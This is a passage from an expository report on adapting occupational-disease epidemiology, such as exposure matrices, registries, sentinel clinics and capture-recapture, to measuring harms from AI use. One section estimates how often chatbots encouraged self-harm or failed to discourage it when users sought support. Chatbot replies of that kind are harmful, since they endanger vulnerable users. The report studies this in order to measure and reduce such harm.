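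Solovieva and colleagues also found a case where the matrix and workers' own reports gave different results. Women who described their workplaces as unsupportive had 2.75 times the odds of depressive symptoms. In a second survey, which used the matrix to assign exposure, the odds ratio was 0.97. Perhaps job titles are a poor guide to how supportive colleagues are, or perhaps depressed women judge their colleagues more harshly. Solovieva and colleagues suspect that the matrix may be more accurate for depression. Correcting for the error rates didn't resolve the question. It moved the odds ratio to 0.79, which would mean that unsupportive workplaces protect women from depressive symptoms. This kind of correction also magnifies other errors in the data.

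Some measurement errors don't dilute an effect. If a matrix gives all saw cutters the true average for saw cutters, individual doses vary around that average, and in a simple linear analysis the estimated effect stays about right but becomes less precise. Statisticians call this Berkson error. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (Cooper, Powers and colleagues, 2026) describes a much worse outcome in a study of silica dust and lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Detailed job histories gave a risk ratio of 2.9 (1.3 to 6.4), but standard occupational codes gave 0.4 (0.2 to 0.9), as if the dust were protective. Dilution alone would have moved the estimate towards 1 but not past it, so the codes must have introduced some other error as well.

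### What counts as exposure to AI

Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal from ambient AI exposure and divide personal exposure into five dimensions: access to AI, tools used, intensity of use, purpose of use, and dependency. A study that measured only how often people use AI would group all daily users together, whatever they used it for.

Dependence is an awkward item on this list because it may result from use. The measure of use must therefore exclude dependence, just as the definition of dependence must exclude heavy use.

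Surveys of individuals can't measure ambient exposure well, since people seldom know about it. A matrix with insurers, hospitals or schools in place of jobs might do better. Each cell would hold the share of decisions that an algorithm made or shaped at that institution in that year, and a researcher would need to know only which of these institutions a person had used and when. The matrix could also include three features of the surroundings that Parikh and colleagues identify: the rules in force, the platform's policies, such as those on safety filters, and the properties of the model, including how often it changes.

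In a nationally representative survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of graduates. About 17% of adults used AI for health, such as through symptom checkers or fitness apps. This share was 30% among Black adults, 16% among white adults and 9% among Hispanic adults, though the figures for the smaller groups are rough.

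The survey measures exposure at one moment and has no health outcomes. Adding them would not have helped much, because 17% of 1,163 is about 200 people, and an illness that strikes 2% a year would produce about four cases a year among them. A survey of a thousand people can measure exposure, but measuring a slow statistical harm requires following tens of thousands for years.

### Logs, memories and donated chats

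AI companies already have logs on many millions of people. But the logs leave out people who never opened an account, so they provide no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers can compare heavy users with light ones, but a light user of one product may be a heavy user of another. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of 408 eligible ChatGPT users who donated data (76.5%) also used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month. Ranking these users by their ChatGPT logs alone would misclassify some of them, which would usually make the risk ratio between heavy and light users too close to 1.

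Questionnaires, by contrast, can cover every product and include people who use none, but the answers may be wrong. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude how they most often used AI for personal questions, then compared the answers with 140,834 messages from their accounts. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use.

Participants mostly erred by overestimating how much they deliberated with the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues separated requests for an answer ("What should I do?") from requests for help in thinking ("What are my options?"). When participants ranked a kind of thinking help among their top three uses, it was actually among their bottom three 40% of the time. The same error occurred 12% of the time for requests that left the judgment or decision to the AI.

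The check has weaknesses. A language model sorted the messages, and its labels matched those of human readers on just under three-quarters of a test sample. Participants may also have understood the categories differently, although 92% of them accepted the resulting report as accurate. They were also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

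People who share their chats with researchers may differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, the 237 who donated their logs had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single than those who declined. People ashamed of a relationship with a chatbot are presumably among the least likely to share their chats.

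Researchers should give everyone the questionnaire, including people who don't use AI, and check the logs of a random subsample. They should estimate the error rates separately for people who are unwell and people who are not. If unwell people overstate their use by even ten points more than the rest, the results will be biased, as in the earlier example.

### Twenty harmed patients, three different rates

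Even with perfect logs, researchers would still have to decide what to count. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) contrasts AI in hospitals with self-driving cars, where regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. A hospital has at least three possible denominators: AI outputs, clinicians' decisions in response to those outputs, and patient encounters that involve AI in any way.

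Suppose a hospital uses AI in the care of 1,000 patients in one month. The software generates 200,000 risk scores and alerts, clinicians make decisions on 4,000 of them, and 20 patients come to harm. That is one harm per 10,000 outputs, five per 1,000 decisions, or 20 per 1,000 patients. If the supplier sets the software to recalculate its scores twice as often, the rate per output halves, although patients are no safer.

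AI outputs are hard to trace, since a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds that no one looks at. Decisions are closer to the care, but most electronic records don't mark which ones involved AI. Patient encounters are the easiest to approximate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that settled the diagnosis.

Choosing a denominator is easier once it is clear who might be harmed. If patients might get worse treatment, the denominator should be patients, and their rate of harm should be compared with that of similar patients treated without AI. If doctors might lose the ability to diagnose unaided, the doctors are the people at risk, and the dose is the number of AI-assisted decisions each has made. Santoro insists on separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group that fares badly.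 He also points out that a rate per AI-assisted decision, however well measured, doesn't show that the AI caused the harm.

Some fields are far from measuring exposure to AI. In hiring, nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but nobody reports how many individual decisions AI influences.

### Could existing scores serve as a matrix?

Something that looks like a job-exposure matrix already exists for AI at work. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does. A task scored 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks.

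Economists use such scores widely, but the scores don't measure exposure in the epidemiologist's sense. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that the GPT-4 score does not record actual AI use. A comparable table for asbestos would list the jobs where fireproofing would have been useful, whether or not workers there were exposed to asbestos.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer models and tested how much it depends on choices made along the way. The most important is the 0.5. Take a job with 40% of its time in tasks that score 1, 30% in tasks that need extra software, and the rest in tasks that score 0. It scores 0.55 at half credit, 0.40 if the extra software earns nothing and 0.70 if it earns full credit. Across the US workforce, the number of people in jobs that score above 0.5 changes enormously:

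| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 score | New index | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Scores for individual jobs also changed between the 2023 score and the fitted index. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. A study of lost skills would have treated court reporters as the more exposed of the two occupations if it used the 2023 score, and market research analysts if it used the fitted index.

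Mouchel and colleagues then compared the scores with usage data from Anthropic, which maps conversations with its Claude models to the same tasks. Across 756 occupations, the correlation was 0.64 for the 2023 score and 0.69 for the fitted index, so the scores accounted for less than half of the variation in use. Even these correlations are inflated, because Anthropic's measure sets usage to zero for every task that the 2023 score rated as out of AI's reach, so the test partly compares the score with itself. Among the tasks rated within reach, the 2023 score was barely better than chance at identifying which ones people used Claude for. The new versions did better, but still ranked a used task above an unused one only about two times in three.

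A second test, which didn't use Anthropic's data, checked whether the scores could separate physical from non-physical tasks, using a list based on research on Microsoft's chatbot. All the scores did this fairly well. They can therefore help distinguish roofers from accountants, but most epidemiologists would want to compare accountants who use AI with accountants who don't.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compared an index of this kind with the AI use that 5,762 workers reported. Workers in higher-scoring jobs reported more AI use, but the link shrank by about a third once the analysis adjusted for their use of other workplace technology. A high score partly identifies people who sit at a computer all day, so any illness caused by that would show up as an effect of AI.

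Usage data alone are not an adequate measure of exposure. Mouchel and colleagues found Claude use in only 7.6% of the tasks they matched, but people may do some of the other tasks with a rival product. Usage data are also counts of conversations rather than workers, so a thousand chats about contracts could come from a thousand lawyers or from ten.

A proper job-exposure matrix for AI would require a large survey asking workers in each occupation what they do with AI and for how long. Solovieva and colleagues wanted at least ten people per job title, but their 4,619 workers provided that for only 61 titles among men and 58 among women, so they had to merge the rest. A French matrix of physical strain that Descatha and colleagues describe used about 35,000 workers. An AI matrix would work well for call centres where every agent must use the same AI system, and badly for professions where people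 choose whether and how to use AI.

### A new model every few months

AI models change while studies are under way. Workers who inhaled asbestos in 1950 and in 1970 inhaled the same mineral, but a person who used ChatGPT in 2023 and in 2026 used quite different systems. A study that follows users for five years will report on models that their makers have since withdrawn, so it is fair to ask how useful its results are. Parikh and colleagues point out that because a chatbot adapts to each user, two people using the same model on the same day don't receive the same exposure, a problem statisticians call multiple versions of treatment. The measurements also go out of date. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), an earlier paper by Mouchel and colleagues, argues that the validity of an AI-exposure score "decays rapidly" as the technology advances.

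Asbestos was not uniform either. Mutetwa and colleagues cite an estimate that, at the same dose, the risk of mesothelioma is about 500 times higher for blue asbestos than for white, and about 100 times higher for brown than for white. Factories also changed their mixtures and ventilation, which is why a job-exposure matrix has a column for each period. Researchers can do the same for AI by recording the product, the model version and the dates of use. If a harm appears among people who used one version heavily but not among users of the next, the earlier version may be the cause, and researchers may be able to treat the change as a natural experiment.

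Model versions are harder to record than decades, though. Companies may alter a model without changing its name, and outsiders cannot identify unannounced changes. Ten versions in five years also divide users into many small groups, most of whose members have used several versions. Records remain comparable only if someone maintains the links between old and new labels. *Time trends in occupational exposure to chemicals in Sweden* had to stop its series in 2013 because the national database adopted new occupational codes that nobody could validly translate into the old ones.

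Researchers can instead define exposure by what people do with AI. Asking a chatbot to decide whether to leave a husband is recognisably the same act whichever model answers. Cheng and colleagues sorted messages from December 2022 to August 2026, spanning several generations of models, into the same categories. Among people's personal questions, the odds that a message asked the AI for a judgment, a decision or finished wording rose by about 40% a year within the same person, a trend that records of model versions would not have shown.

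The kind of use depends partly on the model, however. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them, or one that did neither. Requests of this kind made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the one that did neither. The differences are small, but they mean that a new model can change how people use it as well as the answers they get. The same request may also be harmless with a model that asks questions first but harmful with one that simply agrees. A good study therefore needs to record both the kind of use and the model version.

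The objection is weakest against harms that build up over years. Hardly anyone would suffer a harm that required five years with one unchanged model, because hardly any model lasts that long. People use a succession of models, and a five-year study measures the effect of that succession. Its results apply to the next five years only if the new models share whatever feature of the old ones caused the harm, and researchers can judge that only if they know what the feature was.

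Researchers will also want to reclassify old messages as classification methods improve. Cheng and colleagues protected their participants by keeping only the labels and dates of 140,834 messages, so nobody can reclassify those messages unless the participants donate them again.

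## How can cases be collected when nobody reports an accident?

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of the people harmed as well as a measure of exposure. After an accident, the injured worker, the employer or an inspector usually reports it. When an illness takes 20 years to develop, there is no such event to report, so governments and researchers collect cases in other ways. They search death certificates, examine people who handled the substance, recruit doctors to report cases, ask employers and insurers for their records, or match one set of official records to another. Each method misses some cases, and different methods usually miss different ones.

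### Registries of one disease

Since 1967, Britain has kept a registry of everyone known to have died of mesothelioma. Prabhakaran, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Review of Registries, Databases and Biobanks for Surveillance and Research on Mesothelioma*, explain that its staff worked mainly from death certificates and looked for missing cases in cancer registrations, coroners' and post-mortem reports, and records of industrial death benefit. A case could be recorded without a doctor suspecting asbestos or an employer admitting to using it, as long as someone had identified the cancer correctly.

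The British registry did not routinely collect detailed histories of asbestos exposure, so it could show that deaths were rising but not where most of the victims had been exposed. In Italy and France, interviewers ask patients or their relatives about every job and home, and in France also about schools attended and home renovations. The Italian registry has found unexpected sources of asbestos this way. In France, a panel of pathologists also reviews every suspected case, and since 2023 doctors have been legally required to report cases to the authorities.

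A registry of this kind works best for a disease with almost no other cause. Angiosarcoma, the liver cancer found in the Kentucky plastics workers, is another example. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Disease Surveillance and Reporting Systems* (2011), a survey written in the 1990s for the International Labour Organization, describes a world registry of angiosarcoma cases run by volunteers in companies, government agencies and universities. By 1990 they had collected 157 cases from 11 countries or regions, including ten or more at each of six plants.

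The weak point in collecting cases is diagnosis. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite misdiagnosis rates for mesothelioma of 14% to 50% in developing countries. Even countries experienced with dust disease miss cases. Death certificates listed asbestosis as the cause of 123 deaths among North American insulators between 1977 and 1986. Selikoff's team counted 259 after reviewing medical records, X-rays and tissue samples.

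Few of the feared AI harms have an outcome as distinctive as mesothelioma. The nearest candidates are probably suicides and psychotic episodes that developed during long conversations with a chatbot. Coroners and hospitals could notify a registry, and interviewers could ask the family what the person had used and for how long. This would describe the cases much better than newspapers do, and might show that certain products or features recur. It would not show that chatbots had raised the number of suicides. If 40% of young people who die by suicide had used a chatbot that week, we would still need to know how many other young people had. Interviewers would therefore have to ask comparable people who were well the same questions. France does something similar for mesothelioma (Buralli, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2023, *The Brazilian System for Monitoring Workers and General Population Exposed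 to Asbestos*).

### Registries of exposed people

The other kind of registry lists people before they fall ill. Germany began one for asbestos workers in 1972, and it now holds about 600,000 names, roughly half of them from construction. Companies, insurers, doctors and the workers themselves supply the names, according to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* (Baur, 2018). Every two or three years, a specialist in occupational medicine asks each person about breathing problems, tests their lung function and takes a chest X-ray. A doctor who finds signs of asbestos disease must tell the accident insurers.

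The insurers receive about 9,400 reports of asbestos disease a year, accept about 4,100 as occupational and pay compensation for about 2,500. They accept 80% of reported mesotheliomas but only 20% of reported lung cancers. Counting only accepted cases would therefore miss many cancers that asbestos caused, but counting every report would include many that smoking alone caused.

Repeated examinations can detect a measurable change that comes before serious illness. A blood test, for example, shows how much lead a worker has absorbed. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that by the end of 1993, laboratories in 20 American states were sending high results to the authorities. That year they identified 11,240 adults above the reporting level of 25 micrograms per decilitre, over 90% of whom had been exposed at work. Even if neither the patient nor the doctor had recognised an illness, officials could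 trace the workplace and test the person's colleagues, some of whom could still avoid harm.

These systems find only the people who are on the list and who turn up. Poland has offered yearly examinations to former workers of 28 asbestos plants since 2000, but only about 20% of those eligible had one in the first 14 years. Świątkowska, Szeszenia-Dąbrowska and Wilczyńska (2016) explain in *Medical monitoring of asbestos-exposed workers* that the programme left out construction and shipyards because nobody had accurate exposure records for them. Polish authorities certified only 260 of the country's 2,808 mesotheliomas between 2001 and 2013 as work-related. The missing industries, which include the building trades that proved so dangerous in Britain, are probably one reason so few were certified.

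The Polish figures also show how a new programme can distort a trend. Officials certified about 108 cases of asbestos disease a year in the 1990s and 218 a year in 2001–10. But 43 of the 110 extra cases a year were diseases of the lung lining, which Poland added to its official list only in 2002. Some of the other extra cases arose because asbestos disease appears long after exposure, and some because doctors were looking harder. The totals don't show how many were due to each.

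Belgium has the opposite difficulty, with plenty of examinations but little usable data. Employers there must provide regular check-ups for workers who face defined risks. In *Epidemiological and performance indicators for occupational health services*, Godderis, Johannik and colleagues (2014) asked the outside firms that do most of this work which health and exposure measures they could supply. Only 36 of the 68 measures the firms thought relevant were available. Each firm collected data in its own way, mainly to look after individual patients.

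Follow-up also has to continue after workers leave the job. Brazilian companies that used asbestos must keep examining former workers for 30 years, once every three years after a short exposure and yearly after more than 20 years. Many of these companies went bankrupt or stopped tracking their former workers. The national database, Datamianto, now flags overdue examinations. Creating one worker's record takes about 20 minutes, so a registry the size of Germany's would take 200,000 hours of data entry, or more than 100 people working for a year, not including analysis.

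#### Testing skills with the AI switched off

For lost skills, the equivalent of a lung-function test is a test of the skill. Suppose hospitals are about to introduce software that helps radiologists read scans. A research group could list the radiologists who will use it and, twice a year, test each one without the software on 100 old scans whose correct diagnoses later became clear. Unaided accuracy might fall long before any patient came to harm, because the software would still catch what the radiologists missed.

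Radiologists should take the first test before their hospital introduces the software. Radiologists at hospitals without the software should take the same tests for comparison, because people improve with practice and some sets of scans are harder than others. Participants who change jobs or retire early should stay in the study, since radiologists who have lost confidence may be among the first to leave.

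A radiologist who is right 80% of the time would score between about 72% and 88% on most such tests by chance, so a three-point drop in one person would be undetectable. The average of 400 radiologists would vary by chance by only about 0.2 points, or slightly more, from one test to the next, so a three-point drop would be obvious. If each of the 400 took two three-hour tests a year, they would spend 2,400 hours on them. At $200 an hour that would cost $480,000, which is a lot for a research grant but little for a group of hospitals buying the software.

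Privacy is a bigger obstacle than money. An employer might use a poor score to dismiss someone, and a patient's lawyer might demand to see it. Świątkowska and colleagues list fear of the consequences among the reasons former asbestos workers do not come forward. An independent body should therefore hold the names and give hospitals only averages. If half the radiologists refused to take part, the average would be doubtful, because those who suspected they were getting worse would have the most reason to refuse.

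### One case as a warning

In the 1930s, doctors in New York City investigated every death of a mother in childbirth, and the death rate then fell rapidly. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984; first published in 1983) applied the idea to work. A sentinel health event is a preventable illness, disability or death that serves as a warning, so even one case justifies asking why it happened. The paper lists 50 conditions, each with the substances, industries and occupations that researchers had already linked to it. Some, such as asbestosis, hardly ever occur without exposure at work, while others, such as lung cancer, count only if the patient did one of the listed jobs.

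The list allowed a computer to search death certificates and hospital records for suspicious combinations of disease and job, but only 12 of the 50 American states routinely coded occupation on death certificates. Rutstein and colleagues admitted that a case of mesothelioma might be of little use as a warning, since the workplace could have changed completely in the decades since the exposure. A condition needed published evidence to qualify, so the list could help find new cases of known hazards but was not designed to discover unknown hazards.

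Doctors were an even less reliable source of cases. Rutstein and colleagues describe 67 physicians on a specialist course in lung pathology, more than half of them certified pathologists. Only six recognised a straightforward slide of asbestosis, although such doctors got 75% to 80% of diagnoses right on puzzling slides of diseases unrelated to work. Laws requiring doctors to report cases do not solve this problem. By 1988, 32 states had such laws for at least one occupational disease, but reports led to any follow-up, such as an inspection, in only a third of them.

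The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health responded by concentrating on fewer doctors. *Sentinel event notification system for occupational risks* (1988) describes its programme, SENSOR, which began with a handful of state projects in 1987. State health departments recruited doctors and clinics that were likely to see occupational illness, trained them and told them what became of their reports. In three states, reports of work-related asthma rose sharply. The reports helped officials find dangerous workplaces, but the increase did not show that asthma was becoming more common.

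Influenza surveillance avoids that problem. For decades, family doctors have reported flu-like illness every week. *Sentinel Physicians for the Environment*, a paper about Chile, traces such networks of doctors back to Birmingham, where family doctors reported unusual illness in the 1950s. If the same practices report each week, including weeks with no cases, and the number of their patients is known, the rate of illness among those patients can be calculated.

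#### Sentinel clinics for AI

A network for AI could do both jobs. Its warning list might include delusions centred on a chatbot, a teenager who stops attending school because of a simulated partner, and a junior doctor who cannot do a routine procedure when the software is down. A single case would be reason to examine the product, school or training programme involved. As with the asthma reports, the number of cases reported would depend heavily on how alert the clinics were.

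To measure rates, the clinics would have to ask every new patient about AI use, whether or not it seemed relevant. If doctors asked only when they suspected a chatbot, they would record chatbot use mostly in the patients they already suspected. If 200 psychiatric and student health clinics each saw 500 new patients a year, and two standard questions took two minutes in total, questioning all 100,000 patients would take about 3,300 hours. That is equivalent to two full-time jobs, plus a small central office. Researchers could then see whether companion chatbot use was more common among patients with psychosis than among other patients of the same age, and whether the difference was growing.

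The clinics should send an age band, a type of diagnosis and the two answers, but no names or chat transcripts. Even so, a clinic in a small town may see only one 15-year-old with psychosis in a year, and people there could recognise the case, so the central office should publish figures only for groups of clinics.

### Employers' logs and insurance claims

American employers must keep a log of injuries and illnesses caused by work, and the government surveys a sample of about 250,000 workplaces. An illness usually gets into the log only if the worker mentions it, a doctor connects it with the job and the employer accepts the connection. The log excludes retired workers, and therefore most occupational cancers.

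The logs are better at recording sore wrists, but hard to interpret. Between 1986 and 1992, the number of new disorders from repeated movement, pressure or noise rose from 45,500 to 281,800, while private employment grew by 8.7%. The rate of ordinary injuries hardly changed over roughly the same years. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes the increase both to more disease and to better recognition. As with the Australian telephonists, the logs alone cannot show how much each contributed.

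Compensation claims have an advantage in principle, because an expert has usually examined the case. Few cases get that far. In the early 1980s Selikoff found that fewer than a third of American insulators disabled by asbestos disease had even applied. New York State's figures for dust diseases of the lung in the mid-1980s show how much the choice of source matters:

| Source | People per year |
|---|---|
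| Hospital admissions | 1,049 |
| New compensation awards | 193 |
| Deaths | 95 |

Hospitals had no reason to avoid recording silicosis, whereas a compensation award costs somebody money. The hospital records were also useful for prevention. When a researcher in New Jersey traced silicosis patients to their old workplaces, most of those workplaces had never measured silica in the air, and federal inspectors had never visited most of them.

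AI companies' complaint records resemble employers' logs. The company has an interest in what the records show, and users complain only if they blame the product. The records leave out people who have deleted the app or have not noticed any harm. They also would not cover tools whose developer nobody can trace. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

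Insurers may be more useful. Firms that insure hospitals, law practices and accountants against negligence know both their policies and their claims, as did the insurers who turned asbestos workers away. If these firms added one question to a yearly form, asking each client which tasks it gave to AI, they could compare claim rates within a few years. But they would have a commercial reason to keep the results private, and they would see only errors that led to a claim.

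### Using records that already exist

Some methods need no reports of harm. British death certificates record the person's last occupation, and HSE uses them to calculate a proportional mortality ratio for each trade. If a trade accounts for 2% of all deaths, it is expected to account for about 2% of mesothelioma deaths. The ratio is the actual number of mesothelioma deaths divided by the expected number, times 100. HSE's *Mesothelioma mortality by occupation statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives a ratio of 303 for men in construction and building trades for 2021–24, based on 492 deaths where about 162 would have been expected.

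This method is cheap and covers the whole country, but it has several faults. A carpenter who finished his working life as a security guard counts as a security guard, which makes carpentry look safer and guarding more dangerous. HSE's analysis stops at age 74, which leaves out most of those who now die of mesothelioma. The ratio can also rise when deaths from the disease do not. Among women in professional jobs, it rose from 117 in 2011–20 to 138 in 2021–24 because other deaths in the age range fell faster than these women's mesothelioma deaths, which went from 24 a year to 23.

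The Nordic Occupational Cancer project estimates people's exposures from the occupations they gave in censuses in Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Finland and Iceland, using a job-exposure matrix for each country, and compares the cancers recorded in national registries. A retired electrician with lung cancer is counted even if neither he nor his doctor has ever considered his old job as a cause. The project misses jobs held only between two censuses and illnesses that do not get into a registry.

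An AI version needs a record of exposure that researchers can link to outcomes. The simplest would be two or three questions about what people use AI for, added to a large official survey. In countries where everyone has a personal number, researchers could link the answers to respondents' later hospital admissions and prescriptions. The questions would add little to the survey's cost. The answers would be crude, but the data would include people who use no AI.

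Linking the logs themselves would give far better measurements and create far greater risks. One workable arrangement has four steps:

1. Users give consent, and the company sends a national statistics office their monthly hours by type of use, without any messages.
2. The office matches these people to their health records.
3. It replaces names and personal numbers with codes, and researchers work on the file only inside the office's own computers.
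4. The office publishes results for large groups and sends nothing about individuals back to the company, which would otherwise learn which of its customers had received treatment for depression.

Even with names removed, a birth year, a town and the date of a hospital admission may identify someone. Police, insurers and divorce lawyers could all use a file showing who talked to a chatbot at three in the morning, so a law should deny them access before anyone creates the file. Brazil's asbestos database limits the potential for misuse in another way, by letting regional health staff see only the records of people in their own region.

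Schools could avoid most of this. A ministry of education knows, or could easily ask, when each school introduced an AI tutor, and it already has the results of supervised examinations. Linking the two by school doesn't require any pupil's chat history. It would miss pupils' use of AI at home, which may well be most of their use.

### Estimating the cases on no list

When two incomplete lists cover the same population, their overlap can be used to estimate how many cases both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a clinic network knows of 300 cases of a disorder, a helpline knows of 200, and 60 people are on both lists. If being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, there are about 1,000 cases in total (300 × 200 / 60), of which both lists have missed about 560.

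1. The helpline has found 60 of the clinics' 300 cases, or 20%.
2. If it finds 20% of all cases, its 200 cases are 20% of the total, so the total is 1,000.
3. The two lists together contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 people, so 560 people, or 56%, are on neither.

If a clinic list and a helpline list contain 300 and 200 people, with 60 on both, the estimated total is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. This assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If clinics routinely refer patients to the helpline, the overlap might be 120, and the estimate would drop to 500 even though nothing about the disorder had changed. If the helpline mainly serves people who cannot afford a clinic, the overlap might be 30 and the estimate 2,000. The method also assumes that names can be matched correctly and that both lists use the same case definition.

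Sweden has two suitable lists of workplace injuries. Employers must report injuries to a national register, and workers can claim separately from an insurance company owned by employers' organisations and unions. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, found 70,063 injuries from 2013 in the first and 44,075 in the second, with 31,189 in both. The formula gives a total of about 99,000, so about 16,000 injuries, or 16%, were on neither list. (The paper's text gives 13,522, which does not fit its own lists or its table.)

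The share of injuries missing from the lists varied widely around this average. The lists missed about 15% of injuries among workers in secure jobs and 23% among those with insecure or badly paid work. They missed 3% of injuries that led to a hospital stay and 18% of those for which nobody sought specialist or hospital care. These figures are probably too low, since a worker who knows how to report to one body is likely to know about the other.

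Two other studies show how much the completeness of official records can vary. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared capture-recapture estimates of deaths at work in Norway with a search of four registers. The two agreed, which supports the method, at least for deaths. In the United States, researchers combined three sources for a registry of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a nerve disease that kills most patients within a few years, and found 15,927 cases in 2014. *Prevalence of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in the United States* estimates that the registry missed another 12,578 cases, or 44% of the total.

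Musculoskeletal disorders are even harder to count. The Swedish study excluded them because Swedish law defines an occupational injury as the result of a short event, which rules out damage that builds up over years. A household survey gives some idea of the cases employers miss. In 1988 interviewers questioned 27,408 working Americans, and from the answers researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health estimated that 675,000 people had prolonged hand pain and a medical diagnosis of carpal tunnel syndrome. More than half of them said a doctor or other health professional had attributed the condition to their work, so the researchers estimated that 356,000 cases were work-related.

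Employers had logged 45,500 cases two years earlier, including tendonitis and hearing loss. The survey and the logs are not directly comparable, because the survey counted everyone who had carpal tunnel syndrome and the logs counted only new cases. But if a case lasted five years on average, the survey's 356,000 existing cases would imply about 71,000 new ones a year from carpal tunnel syndrome alone. The survey also left out people who had not worked in the previous 12 months, including any who had stopped because of their hands. It relied on patients' memories of what a doctor had told them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

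Capture-recapture would suit the more recognisable AI harms, such as compulsive use of companion chatbots, if clinics and helplines could match their records without exposing names. It would work badly for harms that people do not recognise. People who blame a chatbot for a breakdown may contact both a clinic and a helpline, but those who see no connection would not mention the chatbot to either. The lists would then overlap heavily and look nearly complete, even though they left out people who had not made the connection. The method is useless for lost skills, because hardly anybody would be on either list.

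### Disease surveillance applied to AI incidents

Two 2026 papers with some authors in common try to get more out of the existing incident databases by treating them as health officials treat incomplete reports of disease. In Mengesha and colleagues' method, the analyst first specifies the population, the exposure, the harmful events to be counted and the period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If exposure has grown faster than harm, harm per use has fallen, and the trend counts as "mitigating" even if total harm is rising. The analyst should not give a figure if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

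Their main example asks how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support about it. The databases were almost no help. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues had one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which they counted as four harms. So they built an estimate from other figures:

1. American weekly users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
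2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to every chatbot and every month gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they inferred that 60% of responses were unsatisfactory until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

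Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so the classification was "mitigating". When the model allowed for uncertainty, the probability of this classification was 59%, compared with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for no classification.

The evidence for an improvement is much weaker than the percentages suggest. The estimate of harm is the estimate of exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so the improvement per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own products. The conclusion could change if other companies' chatbots did not improve at the same pace, or if tests on deliberately difficult conversations are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that the same share of users was in distress throughout, so it could not detect chatbots making more people suicidal. That effect would appear, if anywhere, in health records. Mengesha and colleagues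 conclude that detecting harms too private or diffuse to be reported requires surveys and data from the companies.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of epidemic phases to AI incidents. A type of incident may be unknown, rare, expanding rapidly, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, or rare because controls work. The method corrects incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention where the data allow, then assigns each month to a phase.

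They tested it on self-driving cars, where there is something to check it against. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues assigned phases twice, once from the AI Incident Database and once from the mandatory reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

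kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Much of the failure comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incident. The method classed those months as showing no evidence of harm, a phase that never occurred in the mandatory record. Even in the other 39 months, the two series agreed only about a third of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because journalists cover deaths and injuries while companies must also report minor damage such as scraped bumpers, so a database could follow serious crashes quite well and still fail this test.

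Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should make the judgment, with the statistics as one aid. To demonstrate this, they set the mandatory record aside, read the database's reports and picked out three changes, including the company Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of the three fell near turning points in the mandatory record. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they knew the industry's history and analysed the mandatory record in the same paper. They also say the changes they detected were in how much companies were driving, not in how dangerous the cars were. A fairer test would give the reports to experts who had not seen the collision figures and did not already know the field's history.

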